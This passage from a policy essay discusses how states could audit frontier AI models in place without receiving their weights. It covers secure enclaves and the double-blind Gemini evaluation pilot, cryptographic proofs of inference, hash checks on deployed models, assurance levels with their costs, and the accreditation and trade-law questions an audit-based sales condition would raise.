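Auditors also have secrets to protect, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy".

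A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

1. One of them rents a machine with suitable chips and starts it with software that both accept. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
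2. The machine calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads. The chip signs the hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed report is called an attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the code to run them, and the evaluator sends in the questions and the scoring code. Both use encrypted connections.
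5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. The machine then runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The review in the last step is awkward because the code may also contain secrets. Either side can black out parts of its code, and the software then checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list. For example, adding two tables of numbers is harmless, but opening a network connection could send the evaluator's questions to the developer.

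In August 2026, Google let two outside evaluators test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model without giving them a copy, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, but that rehearsal used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset, all of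 which were public.

The pilot tested the arrangement's secrecy more than it tested Gemini. Trask and colleagues report that the arrangement worked but give no safety scores. The evaluators studied the model's answers without fine-tuning it or reading its activations. An enclave could also allow fine-tuning and access to activations if the developer approved the code.

The pilot also required AVERI to trust Google a good deal. Google couldn't rewrite the model's code to use only open-source parts, so AVERI accepted some code that outsiders couldn't inspect. They also couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to confirm its hash, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire against them, but here the cloud provider, Google, was also the company being tested.

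Protection requires little extra computing power. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1–3% when well-configured models answered questions on a machine with up to eight B200 chips. Training was 10–13% slower, which matters to auditors who want to fine-tune. Poor settings caused slowdowns of 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also gives low figures, with a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

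Model size is a bigger obstacle. Google's pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Eight B200s together have about 1,464 gigabytes, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each but not at two. Larger models need several machines, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the overhead of protecting the traffic between machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting in May, describes current systems as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

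Someone with physical access to the hardware, such as a developer that owns the data centre, may also be able to break the protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory, could extract keys from Intel's and AMD's protected hardware and forge attestations.

Ordinary software mistakes can be just as damaging. Meta uses enclaves to summarise WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed that system and found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough to have let attackers get around the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

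### Proving which model gave an answer

Auditors don't have to rely on the chip maker if the developer supplies a mathematical proof with each answer. Before the audit, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights w, such as a hash, which it can't later match to different weights. For each question x, it returns the answer y and a proof that y = f(x, w, r), where f is the model's computation and r is a random number used to choose among likely words. The auditor's computer checks the proof without access to w.

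Checking a calculation can be much quicker than repeating it. Suppose a computer multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports that the product is C. If each table has n rows and n columns, multiplying them again the usual way takes about n³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers s and compare A(Bs) with Cs, which takes about 3n² steps. If C is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. Running a language model mostly consists of multiplying tables like these. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks that don't require the checker to have the tables.

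Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November, a prototype whose proofs keep the model's weights secret. Anthropic tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary use.

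*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares FlashProve with a rival system and identifies some gaps in FlashProve. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. It doesn't check the random choices between likely words, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes.

Sable can prove a whole reply. For a model with 32 billion weights and 4,096 tokens of text, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one chip, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents. Few developers would accept that for every customer, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. At that rate, proving 10,000 test answers would cost $640 and take about 11 days on one chip. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving the same number of answers from a trillion-weight model would cost about $20,000, which is small compared with the auditors' salaries.

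Sable isn't suitable for closed models yet, because its proofs leak information and about 20,000 of them would expose the weights. It also proves the output of a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, this version's top choice for the next token differed from the original's about 14% of the time. An audit of the modified version would therefore be fully convincing only if customers used that version too.

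Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks randomly chosen paths through the network. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof of a 7-billion-weight model, but the sample could miss a small change. *TOPLOC* takes a compact fingerprint of a model's activations, and in tests it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The checker needs the model, but an enclave holding the audited weights could serve as the checker.

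These methods stop a developer from substituting another model's answers, but none of them can prove that an answer is safe. The auditor still has to ask good questions and judge the replies.

### Matching the audited model to the one on sale

Trusted hardware can check the hash for customers who use a model over the internet. During the audit, the enclave calculates the hash and signs it with the results, and the auditor prints it in the report. The machines that later serve customers start in protected mode, hash the weights they load and sign the result. The customer's software sends a random number, which the machine has to include in its signed message so that it can't reuse an old message. If the hash matches the one in the report, the machine has loaded the audited weights.

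One machine that passes the check is weak evidence about a data centre with thousands. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted outputs from a single chip may not give auditors enough information. But in Trask and colleagues' design, each enclave creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in its attestation. A customer who encrypts a question with that key knows that only that enclave can read it, so the attestation covers the machine that handles their question, whatever the other machines are doing.

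Any update to the weights changes the hash, even if the developer only compresses each weight from two bytes to one to save money. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on change. A regulator could mark an updated model as "under review" and allow, for example, 30 days for the short tests that minor retraining would require.

A developer can also change the product without affecting this hash, for example by giving the model a web browser or loading a small add-on that alters its answers. The hardware could hash the whole product, but then fixing a typo in the standing instructions would invalidate the certificate. Separate hashes for the weights, add-ons, filters and instructions would be more practical. The report could require an exact match for some of these and let the developer change others within tested limits.

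Even this covers only the developer's system. If another company builds a medical app on the model and adds its own instructions and patient records, the hashes show that the app uses an audited model, but someone else has to audit the app itself.

### What each level of assurance needs

Brundage and colleagues match four levels of assurance to the access that auditors need for each. Their cost estimates are very rough. In January 2026, they set dates for the top two levels, assuming that large investments would begin soon.

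| Level | Typical access | Time and cost | What it can miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | An API to several versions of the model, with filters on or off. Token probabilities and some internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Some model internals, and versions without safeguards. Samples of training data and logs, incident records and staff interviews | Months, $1 million or more | Problems in parts that auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
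| 3, high | White-box access to all models. Training data, continuous monitoring and the right to examine any system or decision | Several years, several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, short-notice visits, physical tests of chips and several independent teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

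They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second for the leading companies. The fourth is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

None of the levels requires the auditor to take a copy away. A ministry with a full copy of the weights would still fall short of the second level, which requires staff interviews, incident records and a check that customers get the same model. In this respect, auditors get more from inspecting in place than from receiving a copy.

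### A sales condition based on an audit report

An importing state could use these methods without asking for the model. Its law would let a developer sell one of the most capable models only with a current audit report from an accredited auditor. The auditor would inspect the model in place, and no government would receive the weights. The report would include the criteria, the assurance level, the findings, the hashes of the audited version and the conditions that would make the report expire. The regulator would have to refuse the sale if the model failed the audit.

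The second level seems a reasonable requirement for the leading developers. Auditors could use an extended interface for most tests, an enclave for secret questions and a supervised room for records. The hardware checks on deployed models could be added once they work on the largest models.

Accreditation would keep a developer from hiring a friendly consultant and calling the result an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose different certificates for different specialities, and a body that audits the auditors. Their model is the US board that sets standards for financial auditors and inspects their work, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Under an international rule, each state could accredit auditors to a common standard and let the other states inspect how it accredits them. The US standards agency NIST is already working with OpenMined on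 evaluations that protect both sides' data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

States would also recognise each other's reports. If twenty countries each demanded their own audit at the second level, the developer would pay at least $20 million and its staff would answer the same questions twenty times. With recognition, one thorough audit could serve all twenty countries, and no ministry would hold a copy that could leak.

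The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement offers a precedent from security testing. Its members, about thirty countries, accept each other's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. But the general obligation covers only fairly basic levels of testing, because governments prefer to rely on their own experts or close allies for deeper testing. AI inspection could easily follow the same pattern, with wide recognition of results at the first level and recognition only among small groups of allies at the third.

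Some of those groups may already be forming. In April 2026 Britain said it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and share what its institute had learned about testing models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### Whether trade law and the home government would allow it

A source-code clause should not block a condition that requires only a report on the weights, the running system and the company's records. Brundage and colleagues do not explicitly include source code in the access they list for the first two levels.

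In the enclave method, each side reviews the other's code before the test, so a law that prescribed the method would make the developer show the auditor at least part of its source code. The state could address this problem by letting developers choose another way to satisfy the auditor, or by writing the rule under an agreement that expressly allows inspection before a sale, like the one between India and the EU. If the state had to rely on a general exception, it could at least show that it had chosen a less restrictive measure than making developers hand over a copy.

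Accepting reports only from a few friendly countries could look like discrimination against the rest, so the state should accept reports from any country that meets the common standard.

A home government has less reason to object when no weights leave the country. If an American auditor with American staff tests an American model in California, nothing crosses the border until the auditor sends the report, which can leave out dangerous details. A foreign auditor working there might still need an export licence, and a remote interface that returns activations may disclose more than the traditional rule for remote software was designed for.

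The home government could still stop the audit, as the American measures of June and September 2026 showed, and no inspection design can prevent this. The importing state should therefore decide in advance what happens when a report is late or a government blocks it. It might keep the model out of hospitals and power stations but allow ordinary use for six months, so that a diplomatic quarrel doesn't immediately end its citizens' access.

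### Objections to inspection in place

A developer that controls the building, the machines and the network has many chances to mislead auditors. Auditors can take away some of that control by running tests on machines rented from a third party. They can also visit at short notice and compare the audited model's answers with those from ordinary accounts bought under other names. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw the unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

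Sensors outside the machines could also help. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes early work on identifying roughly what AI chips are doing from their power use. A developer can't fake these readings just by changing the software that reports to the auditor. A determined cheat with physical access could probably still beat a level-two audit, but could also send a ministry the wrong weights if required to hand over a copy.

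Auditor capture is harder to prevent. Paying auditors the same whatever they find isn't enough, because an auditor may soften a report in the hope of more work. In other fields, auditors often have to earn less than 10% or 15% of their fees from any one client. AI has so few leading developers that Brundage and colleagues doubt auditors could meet such a limit. It would be better to charge all developers a fee and let the regulator assign the auditor, much as it could assign private laboratories to review code.

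The pool of experts is also small. Google employees and AVERI staff, including Brundage, co-wrote the report on the Gemini pilot. That is normal for a research project but would be a poor arrangement for an audit that decides whether Google may sell a product. Waiting periods between jobs would help, though strict ones could leave nobody qualified. Government examiners have the same problem, as the Russian code reviews showed.

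Countries without a place on the audit team have a different complaint, which is that they may learn too little from the audit. A Brazilian regulator might receive twelve pages from an auditor in London about a model in California, with the important parts blacked out. Regulators in participating states should get the full report under strict secrecy, but the home government may object to sharing it with some of them. Regulators also need to ask their own questions, since a general audit may not cover Brazilian elections or medical advice in Portuguese.

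Singapore's part in the Gemini pilot is the best example so far of how a state can inspect a model without receiving a copy. A small country tested an American company's closed model on local concerns without revealing its questions to the company. Other states could do the same at fairly low cost once lawyers and engineers have agreed on standard terms. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing does.

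These states would still depend on chips from American companies. Parts of the chips' built-in software are secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues reply that this software is the same for every customer, so nobody can use it to single out one victim. But a state that fears American intelligence agencies will worry about a flaw that works against everybody. Open hardware designs might eventually reassure such a state.

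A copy would also let a state continue its tests after a quarrel with the developer's government, which it couldn't do with in-place inspection. The developer could leave an encrypted copy in protected hardware in a neutral country and promise not to withdraw it, but then the weights would have crossed a border and there would be another copy to steal.
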